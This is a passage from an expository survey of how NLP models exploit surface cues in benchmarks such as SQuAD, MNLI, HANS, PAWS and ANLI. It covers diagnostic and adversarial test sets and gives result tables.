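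*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and then altered the development set. Shuffling the sentences of each passage lowered F1 only from 75.6 to 70.5, so most questions do not depend on sentence order. Cutting each question to its first half lowered F1 to 36.4, and keeping only the first word lowered it to 22.8.

F1 rose again, to 49.5, with no question. Sen and Saffari attribute the rise mainly to the unanswerable questions, on which a model gets full marks by giving no answer.

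In another experiment they replaced the answers to 90% of the answerable training questions with random spans. BERT still scored 32.1 F1 on answerable questions, down from 78.5, which they take as a sign that part of the test set is trivial. A simpler explanation is that BERT learned from the correct answers that remained, about 8,700 of SQuAD 2.0's roughly 87,000, while the random spans gave it no consistent competing rule to learn.

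Negation in a SQuAD 2.0 question is also a cue that the question is unanswerable. In an earlier version of their paper, Sen and Saffari report that 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. When they negated every development question and counted declining to answer as correct, BERT scored 97.9. It could have done so by declining whenever it detected a negation. But "n't" and "never" occur in only 5% of the unanswerable questions, so the cue cannot explain much of BERT's ordinary score.

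### Removing nouns and shuffling words

Researchers have also looked for surface cues by deleting words that a human reader would need. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, removed word classes from MNLI. Without nouns, one entailed hypothesis becomes "The third was a different from the first two". BERT, fine-tuned on normal MNLI, scored 83.7% on the matched development set and 69.8% after they removed every noun. When they kept only nouns and verbs, its accuracy fell to 52.9%. They concluded that BERT was using cues that remained after the deletions.

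Large language models may also score well because they saw MNLI in pretraining and recognise a pair even with words missing. This would be contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their source texts in a model's pretraining data. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) set out to separate contamination from the use of surface cues. They tested eight language models without fine-tuning them, asking each for a one-word answer. Four have openly available weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3, whose pretraining data are public. They used the other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, through a hosting service. For comparison, they fine-tuned several smaller models, including RoBERTa, a variant of BERT pretrained for longer on more text.

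They altered the texts in up to 19 ways, including removing one word class, keeping only certain classes, shuffling the words and removing the premise. Since the systems start from different accuracies, they report how much of its above-chance performance each one retains:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here s_clean is the score on normal text, s_pert the score on altered text and c the score for guessing. An R of 100 means no loss, and 0 means a fall to chance. RoBERTa, for instance, scores 87.8% on normal MNLI and has an R of 72 without nouns. With chance at 33.3%, its accuracy without nouns is 33.3 + 0.72 × (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72.5%. (The measured value is 72.8%, and the difference comes from rounding R.)

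Accuracy alone can exaggerate the loss. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of MNLI pairs, and its R was 22. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all pairs before choosing the answer with the highest remaining score, which raised R to 49. They call the result centred accuracy, but could not calculate it for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which returned no answer scores.

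With nouns removed, the systems that answered directly retained 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. The same systems retained 14–29% on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators tried to write hypotheses that strong models would get wrong. Mistral Large 3 had the lowest MNLI figure, which could be an underestimate because it is based on uncorrected accuracy. Model size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter OLMo models retained 68% and 70%. When the words were shuffled, the four open models also retained more on MNLI (32–52%) than on ANLI (2–18%).

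The contrast is smaller in percentage points. Removing nouns lowered the open models' centred accuracy by 17–26 points on MNLI and 22–33 on ANLI's first round. R is lower on ANLI partly because the models start closer to chance there. ANLI's pairs also depend much more on numbers, since removing numerals leaves the open models with 96–98% of their performance on MNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI. Because the datasets differ in more than their cues, comparing them cannot by itself establish that shortcuts explain the difference.

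Grok 4.7, which generates reasoning before it answers, was the exception, retaining 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. But this is weak evidence that reasoning removes the contrast, because it comes from a single model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran on only 400 items per task.

### Memorised items or familiar cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for contamination in three ways. First, they hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. If the word did not appear elsewhere in the item, the model recovered it 23–35% of the time, about as often for ANLI as for MNLI. Second, they measured the probability that models assigned to the rarest words in each item. The larger OLMo model assigned the highest probabilities in ANLI's first two rounds, which use Wikipedia passages. Third, they searched public pretraining data for 13-word sequences from the items. They found matches for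 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, 21% of MNLI's premises, and 1–4% of long hypotheses from either dataset.

If memorisation made models robust, ANLI should have been the more robust of the two, and pairs whose premises were in the pretraining data should have lost less than other pairs. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a difference with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about four, and the seven differences went in both directions.

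The shortcut explanation instead predicts that scores will fall less on easy pairs, those a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, unless the alteration removes the cues. Results for Qwen3.8-27B and both OLMo models fit this prediction. Without nouns, the larger OLMo model lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes cues such as "not", "no" and "never", all three models lost 2.3–4.4 points more on easy pairs. The other models did not show this pattern consistently on MNLI, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy pairs when nouns were removed.

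To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items with premises from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles, one that followed MNLI's instructions and examples and one that avoided known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only pairs for which every label matched the intended one. This left 168 MNLI-style pairs and 148 cue-free pairs, plus 52 pairs from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

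The table gives R for each system.

| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
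| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight language models, including Grok 4.7, retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free ones. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free pairs. This reversal is the more persuasive result because it is hard to explain by a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

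Some individual differences are small. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R differs by only 4 between the two styles without nouns, while sampling error on 168 pairs is about 5. It is reassuring that all eight models agree, but they labelled the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would provide.

The MNLI-style pairs also have stronger cues than MNLI itself. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on these pairs, compared with 54.3% on MNLI and 41.9% on the cue-free pairs. The new items therefore show that shortcuts can produce the pattern without memorisation, but may exaggerate its size.

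Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge several other limitations. Most of the new pairs had only one annotator, none of the annotators was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses are longer. The search of pretraining data covered the corpus for OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and would miss paraphrased copies. They tested only English and used one prompt per task. They also say the new items cannot rule out memorisation of MNLI itself, particularly by the hosted models, whose training data are unknown.

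Robustness to missing words can have other causes too. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance performance on yes-or-no questions without the passages. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably used biomedical knowledge rather than cues in the wording.

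### What a cue-only baseline can prove

If a classifier can score well on a benchmark from surface cues alone, a high score on that benchmark cannot show whether a model used those cues or made the intended inference.

If a model has accuracy a and a cue-only classifier has accuracy b on the same items, then the model is right and the classifier is wrong on at least a − b of the items. RoBERTa scores 87.8% on MNLI's matched development set and the hypothesis-only classifier scores 54.3%, so RoBERTa gets at least 33.5% of the pairs right for reasons that this classifier does not capture. The scores don't show how RoBERTa reached its answers on the pairs that both get right.

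Removing words also doesn't show whether a model relies on surface cues when the sentences are complete. The model must still label a pair without nouns, and the remaining cues may be its best guide. It could rely on "never" when the rest of the sentence makes no sense, yet compare the two sentences properly when they are complete. Results on the cue-free pairs fit this possibility, since all eight language models labelled 93–98% of them correctly in their original form. The models can evidently do without the best-known cues, but may still use them when they are present.

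A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a cue-only baseline scores poorly on it, as SQuAD's matching rule shows. A hypothesis-only classifier would also miss the shortcut of predicting entailment from shared words, because it isn't given the premise. Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires a diagnostic set, such as pairs in which the premise entails a hypothesis containing "not".

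## Diagnostic sets that separate a shortcut from the intended rule

The best-known diagnostic set for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS tests whether models predict entailment only because the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise.

### Three heuristics and thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues test three versions of this shortcut, which they call heuristics:

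- The lexical-overlap heuristic predicts entailment if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.
- The subsequence heuristic predicts entailment if the hypothesis is an unbroken sequence of words from the premise.
- The constituent heuristic predicts entailment if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

Each heuristic is right about some pairs and wrong about others:

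| Heuristic | Entailed pair | Non-entailed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

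A program generated the HANS pairs from 30 templates, ten for each heuristic. Of each ten, five produce entailed pairs and five produce non-entailed ones. For example, the subsequence template "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb, can produce the pair "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template has 1,000 pairs, which makes 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The three groups do not overlap, because no hypothesis in the lexical-overlap group is a subsequence of its premise and none in the subsequence group is a constituent of its premise.

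McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that are plausible in any combination. This avoids hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a model could reject for implausibility alone. For templates that depend on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI's training set.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in many of its pairs. For example, if the premise is "The judge helped the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the label could be neutral because the actor may also have helped, or contradiction because most readers would assume that the actor did not. To score a model trained on MNLI's three labels, McCoy and colleagues take its most probable label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.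 Adding the probabilities of neutral and contradiction before choosing the label made little difference.

### Why an overall score is not enough

Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed. If a model is right on a share e of the entailed pairs and a share n of the non-entailed pairs, its overall accuracy is

$$A = \frac{e+n}{2}$$

A model that always follows the heuristics has e = 1 and n = 0, so it scores 50%. Random guessing and always answering "non-entailment" also score 50%, so researchers need to report e and n separately. If a paper gives only A, readers can still infer that n is at least 2A − 1, since e cannot exceed 1. For example, an overall score of 80% implies at least 60% on the non-entailed pairs.

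BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI and 95–99% on the entailed pairs in each of the three groups. On the non-entailed pairs, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Its accuracy also varied by template. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with the hypothesis "The presidents saw the tourists", but on none of the pairs that swapped subject and object.

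McCoy and colleagues think BERT's errors on HANS come mostly from its training data, because earlier work had found that BERT handles subject–verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI's training set, BERT scored almost 100% on every part of HANS and no worse on MNLI. BERT could evidently represent the difference between "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", but it had not learned from MNLI that this difference matters for entailment.

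### One hundred fine-tuning runs

BERT's score on HANS also depends heavily on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the output layer.

| Test data | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
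| HANS lexical overlap, entailed | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS subsequence, entailed | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| HANS constituent, entailed | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| HANS lexical overlap, non-entailed | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS subsequence, non-entailed | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS constituent, non-entailed | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The runs scored within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI but differed by up to 50 points on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. On pairs that swap subject and object, one run scored 0% and another 66%.

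MNLI's own test data could hardly have revealed these differences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic. At that rate, the matched development set would contain about seven such examples, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

The standard deviation between runs on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs is 12 points, about twenty times the sampling error from using 5,000 test pairs. If researchers compare two equally good training methods with one run of each, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 17 points. A more reliable comparison would need more runs of each method rather than more test pairs.

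McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the network's parameters fit MNLI equally well, and that chance determines which one training reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that runs that did well on lexical overlap and runs that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of parameter settings that fit the training data well, surrounded by settings that fit worse.

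### Rare counterexamples in the training data

The heuristics give the right label for most of the MNLI training pairs they apply to. The training set has 2,158 pairs that support the lexical-overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical-overlap heuristic, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule about negation from these and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else.

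Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that pretrained models do better on HANS to the extent that they learn from these few counterexamples. They fine-tuned several models for up to 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and averaged five runs of each:

| Model | MNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
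| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

To test their explanation, they ranked MNLI's neutral and contradictory training pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, then removed the pairs with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect.

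This is good evidence that pretraining alone does not teach a model to ignore word overlap, but it doesn't show how few counterexamples would be enough. The removed 6.4% of the training set is about 25,000 pairs. Tu and colleagues count only 727 non-entailed pairs with complete overlap (more than the 261 above, presumably because they matched words differently), so most of the removed pairs must have had only partial overlap.

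Models also learn the counterexamples late. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Checkpoints that are equally accurate on MNLI can therefore differ a great deal on HANS.

### Paraphrases made of the same words

The same shortcut exists in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has 364,000 training pairs, two questions with the same words are nearly always paraphrases. Tu and colleagues found only 247 exceptions.

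PAWS, which Yuan Zhang and colleagues released in 2019, contains sentence pairs with high word overlap, many of which differ in meaning. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". The researchers generated pairs by swapping words within sentences or by translating sentences into another language and back, and people then checked the results. One version of PAWS is based on questions from QQP and another on sentences from Wikipedia.

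PAWS is harder than HANS. After fine-tuning on QQP, BERT-base scored 90.8% on QQP but only 36.1% on the QQP version of PAWS, where RoBERTa-base scored 42.6%. Larger models and more pretraining helped much less on PAWS than on HANS. Tu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of PAWS's sentences, which average 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS and have more complex syntax. When they fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. Whether a few hundred counterexamples are enough may depend on the pattern a model has to learn.

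### Contrast sets and edited pairs

HANS tests shortcuts that its makers had already identified. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that does not require identifying a shortcut first. Experts on a dataset edit an item from its test set in several small ways, most of which change the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The edits leave most surface cues unchanged, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to give the same answer to every version. Unlike the makers of adversarial sets, the experts do not consult a model while they write the edits.

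Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. For M sets, where x_ij is item i of set j and y_ij its correct answer, consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\prod_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_{ij}) = y_{ij}]$$

The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single error makes the whole product 0. Consider an invented contrast set with the premise "The doctor near the actor paid the lawyer":

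| Hypothesis | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor paid the lawyer. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The lawyer paid the doctor. | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| The doctor paid the actor. | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| The doctor did not pay the lawyer. | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| The actor paid the lawyer. | Non-entailment | Entailment |

The model got four of the five items right, an accuracy of 80%, but its consistency on this set is 0. Its one mistake was on the item whose hypothesis is an unbroken sequence of words from the premise. If it made one such mistake in each of 100 sets of five, its accuracy would be 80% and its consistency 0%. If it instead got every item wrong in 20 sets and every item right in the other 80, both figures would be 80%. For sets of k items and an accuracy of a, consistency can range from 1 − k(1 − a), or 0 if that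 is negative, to a.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. These do not include MNLI or SQuAD, but several test reading comprehension. For DROP, whose questions require arithmetic or comparison, their edits included changing "shortest" to "longest" in a question and swapping the dates of two events in the passage. The model they tested scored 79.9 F1 on the original test set and 54.2 on the edited questions, with a consistency of 39.0%.

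On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, a RoBERTa model scored 86.1% on the original test set, 71.1% on 339 edited items and 59.0% for consistency over 70 sets. It got about 98 edited items wrong in at most 29 sets, an average of more than three per failed set. The two accuracy figures alone don't show that its errors are concentrated in certain passages.

Edited items might be harder or have worse labels. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered items from four of the datasets themselves, and nobody answered items they had written. They lost only 0.4 to 3.0 points on three datasets, but 6.8 on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset on which the model lost 15.1. Difficulty could therefore explain a substantial part of the Quoref result, though not most of it.

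Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to edit 2,500 SNLI pairs. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels while keeping the premise fixed, then rewrote the premise in the same way while keeping the hypothesis fixed. One original pair has the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" and the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Other workers checked the new labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data.

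Editing the premise rules out hypothesis-only cues. The original premise and its two edited versions are paired with the same hypothesis, but each pair has a different label. A hypothesis-only classifier must give all three pairs the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. BERT fine-tuned on the original SNLI pairs lost more than 30 points on pairs with edited premises. Fine-tuning it on the original and edited pairs together improved its scores considerably.

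### Stress tests and CheckList

Aakanksha Naik and colleagues built the NLI stress tests, released in 2018, by automatically altering existing data or generating new pairs by rule. Some of the tests measure a particular skill, such as recognising antonyms or reasoning about numbers. Others add irrelevant text or spelling mistakes. One adds "and true is true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses. This lowers their word overlap with the premise without affecting the label, so a model that relies on overlap may stop predicting entailment. HANS tests for the opposite error, where a model wrongly predicts entailment because overlap is high.

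CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) is a method for writing many small tests, much as software engineers test each function of a program. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each. Minimum functionality tests use simple items that any competent model should get right. In question answering, for example, the passage might be "Anna is taller than Maria" and the question "Who is shorter?" Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo, while directional expectation tests make a change that should affect it in a known way.

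In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues ran CheckList on 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on QQP and SQuAD. All the QQP models scored above 89% on QQP's own test data, but none scored above 95% on even half of the 53 CheckList tests for that task. Larger models generally did better, though the improvement levelled off well short of a perfect score.

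Low scores on such simple items are informative even though the tests are artificial. But an average over CheckList tests has no clear meaning, because it depends on how many tests someone happened to write for each ability.

### Results for newer models

Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o on HANS in 2025, giving it an instruction but no examples. It scored 82%, which implies at least 64% on the non-entailed pairs. They also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI ten times. The resulting models averaged 52% and predicted entailment for 94.7% of the pairs, which implies that they were right on about 97% of the entailed pairs and 7% of the non-entailed ones.

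Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a formal representation of each sentence's meaning alongside the text. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. They found that the added representations exaggerate small differences between sentences, which makes GPT-4o predict non-entailment more often. This tendency happens to help on HANS, so the higher score is not evidence of better inference.

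In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) put eight labelled examples in each prompt, taken from SNLI for the NLI tests and from QQP for PAWS.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | NLI stress tests | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 88.1% | 78.3% | 83.7% | 65.2% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 89.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 65.2% |

Honda and Oka do not split the HANS scores by label. If half of their sample was non-entailed, GPT-4o was right on at least 76% of those pairs. PAWS is again the harder test, with scores 18 points below those on QQP. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

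Fine-tuning larger models on NLI data helps with some heuristics more than others. Among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy, the best HANS scores Gupta and colleagues found were 98.9% for lexical overlap, 70.3% for subsequences and 71.2% for constituents.

Fine-tuning on a small part of MNLI could make a model more likely to learn the shortcut, because a small sample may contain no counterexamples. MNLI has 727 complete-overlap counterexamples among 392,702 pairs, so a random sample of 500 pairs contains 0.9 on average, and about 40% of such samples contain none.

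Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, studied this kind of ambiguity with arithmetic. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples, each with two numbers and an answer that could be reached either by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second. On test items where the two rules give different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. When they built a written description of the intended rule into the training objective, the model followed that rule on at least 96% of items, whichever of the two they had chosen.

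This is only an analogy for MNLI, because a language model learns something about entailment in pretraining, but its pretraining doesn't favour either of these arithmetic rules over the other.

### Are the templates too artificial?

Some sentences in HANS are unnatural, such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", and some of its labels are open to dispute. One template treats "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" as entailing that the actor slept. But "before" does not always imply that the later event happened, since someone can defuse a bomb before it explodes. Crowdworkers scored only 76% on HANS, even after McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions, while three linguists scored 97%.

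Awkward sentences could explain a low score, but not why BERT was right on nearly all of the entailed pairs and few of the non-entailed ones. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both, with 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs correct. Many of the pairs BERT got wrong also read naturally, such as those about doctors visiting lawyers.

BERT makes similar errors on sentences from other sources. On an independent set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, it got all of the entailed pairs right but only 26–28% of the non-entailed ones. In MNLI, all 100 fine-tuned versions of BERT mislabelled a contradiction about a man who leaves one horse and borrows another. The hypothesis reuses most of the premise's words but swaps the horses' names.

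The small number of constructions is a more serious problem when a model does well. After fine-tuning on HANS-like pairs, BERT scored almost 100% on HANS, but it may have learned the templates rather than the grammar. To find out, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added training data and tested BERT on those. Its accuracy on pairs that swapped subject and object rose from 0% to 100%.

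BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on entailed passives, such as the premise "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. The full set of templates would not have revealed that it had replaced one shortcut with another.

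## Test items written to defeat models

An adversarial test set is written using a model's mistakes as a guide, whereas HANS was designed to test for shortcuts chosen in advance.

### A misleading sentence at the end of the passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to each SQuAD passage. The sentence shares many words with the question and contains a phrase that looks like an answer, so a model that relies on the matching rule that Weissenborn and colleagues described will tend to select that phrase. The procedure, called AddSent, works as follows:

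1. Alter the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Generate a false answer. The program has one ready-made false answer for each of 26 answer types. Here it chooses "Central Park".
3. Turn both into a statement. About 50 hand-written rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
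4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.
5. Append the sentence to the passage. The question and the correct answer stay the same.

The original answer stays correct because of the first step. A statement about NBC's foreign distribution cannot answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution.

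In another example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives John Elway's name and age. An ensemble of BiDAF models, recurrent networks that predate BERT, answered correctly. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

The crowdworkers may approve up to five versions of a sentence. AddSent runs the model on all of them and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so the test set differs from model to model. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved version at random without running any model, so every model is tested on the same passages. This makes it closer to a diagnostic set than an adversarial one.

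Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The table gives F1.

| Model | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| SEDT (ensemble) | 80.1 | 46.5 | 35.0 |
| BiDAF (ensemble) | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 |
| Mnemonic Reader (ensemble) | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 |
| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 47.7 | 37.4 |
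| jNet | 78.6 | 47.0 | 37.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single) | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| ReasoNet (single) | 78.2 | 50.3 | 39.4 |
| MPCM (single) | 77.0 | 50.0 | 40.3 |
| SEDT (single) | 76.9 | 44.8 | 33.9 |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| BiDAF (single) | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| Match-LSTM (ensemble) | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 |
| Match-LSTM (single) | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 |
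| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

These averages include some unaltered passages, because the program leaves a passage alone if it finds nothing in the question to change or if the crowdworkers approve no version of the sentence. The drop on altered passages alone must be larger.

Jia and Liang also gave the passages to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three. People scored 92.6 on the original passages, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. The AddSent figure exaggerates the effect on people because it counts the worst result from up to five versions of each passage. If a group of three had an independent 5% chance of a mistake on each version, it would have a 23% chance of at least one mistake in five. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison. It lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the models' scores by 28.8 on average.

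The wrong answers also show that the added sentences caused the errors. Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the models had answered correctly before AddSent and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these cases the model selected words from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. In a check of 100 errors by the BiDAF ensemble, only one added sentence could pass as an answer to the question.

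Training on such passages protected a model only against sentences like those it had seen. When Jia and Liang added uncorrected AddSent sentences to the training data, BiDAF's F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like Jeff Dean. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes placing the sentences at random positions and varying the false answers, so that a model can't rely on either rule.

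### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write the difficult items from scratch. For each item, a worker received a short passage as the premise and one of the three labels, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. A model then labelled the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

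Two other people then checked each hypothesis the model got wrong, and a third broke ties. Nie and colleagues discarded pairs on which the checkers and the writer could not agree. In one verified pair, the premise describes a goose that runs onto a rugby field while the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The premise entails this, but the model predicted neutral.

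After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the extra data, and writers in the next round tried to produce items that the new model would get wrong.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-large | Several RoBERTa models, one picked at random each turn | Several RoBERTa models, one picked at random each turn |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
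| Sources of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share of written pairs that were verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

The researchers converted FEVER, a set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, to NLI pairs. The development and test sets contain only verified errors, but the training sets also contain pairs that the model labelled correctly.

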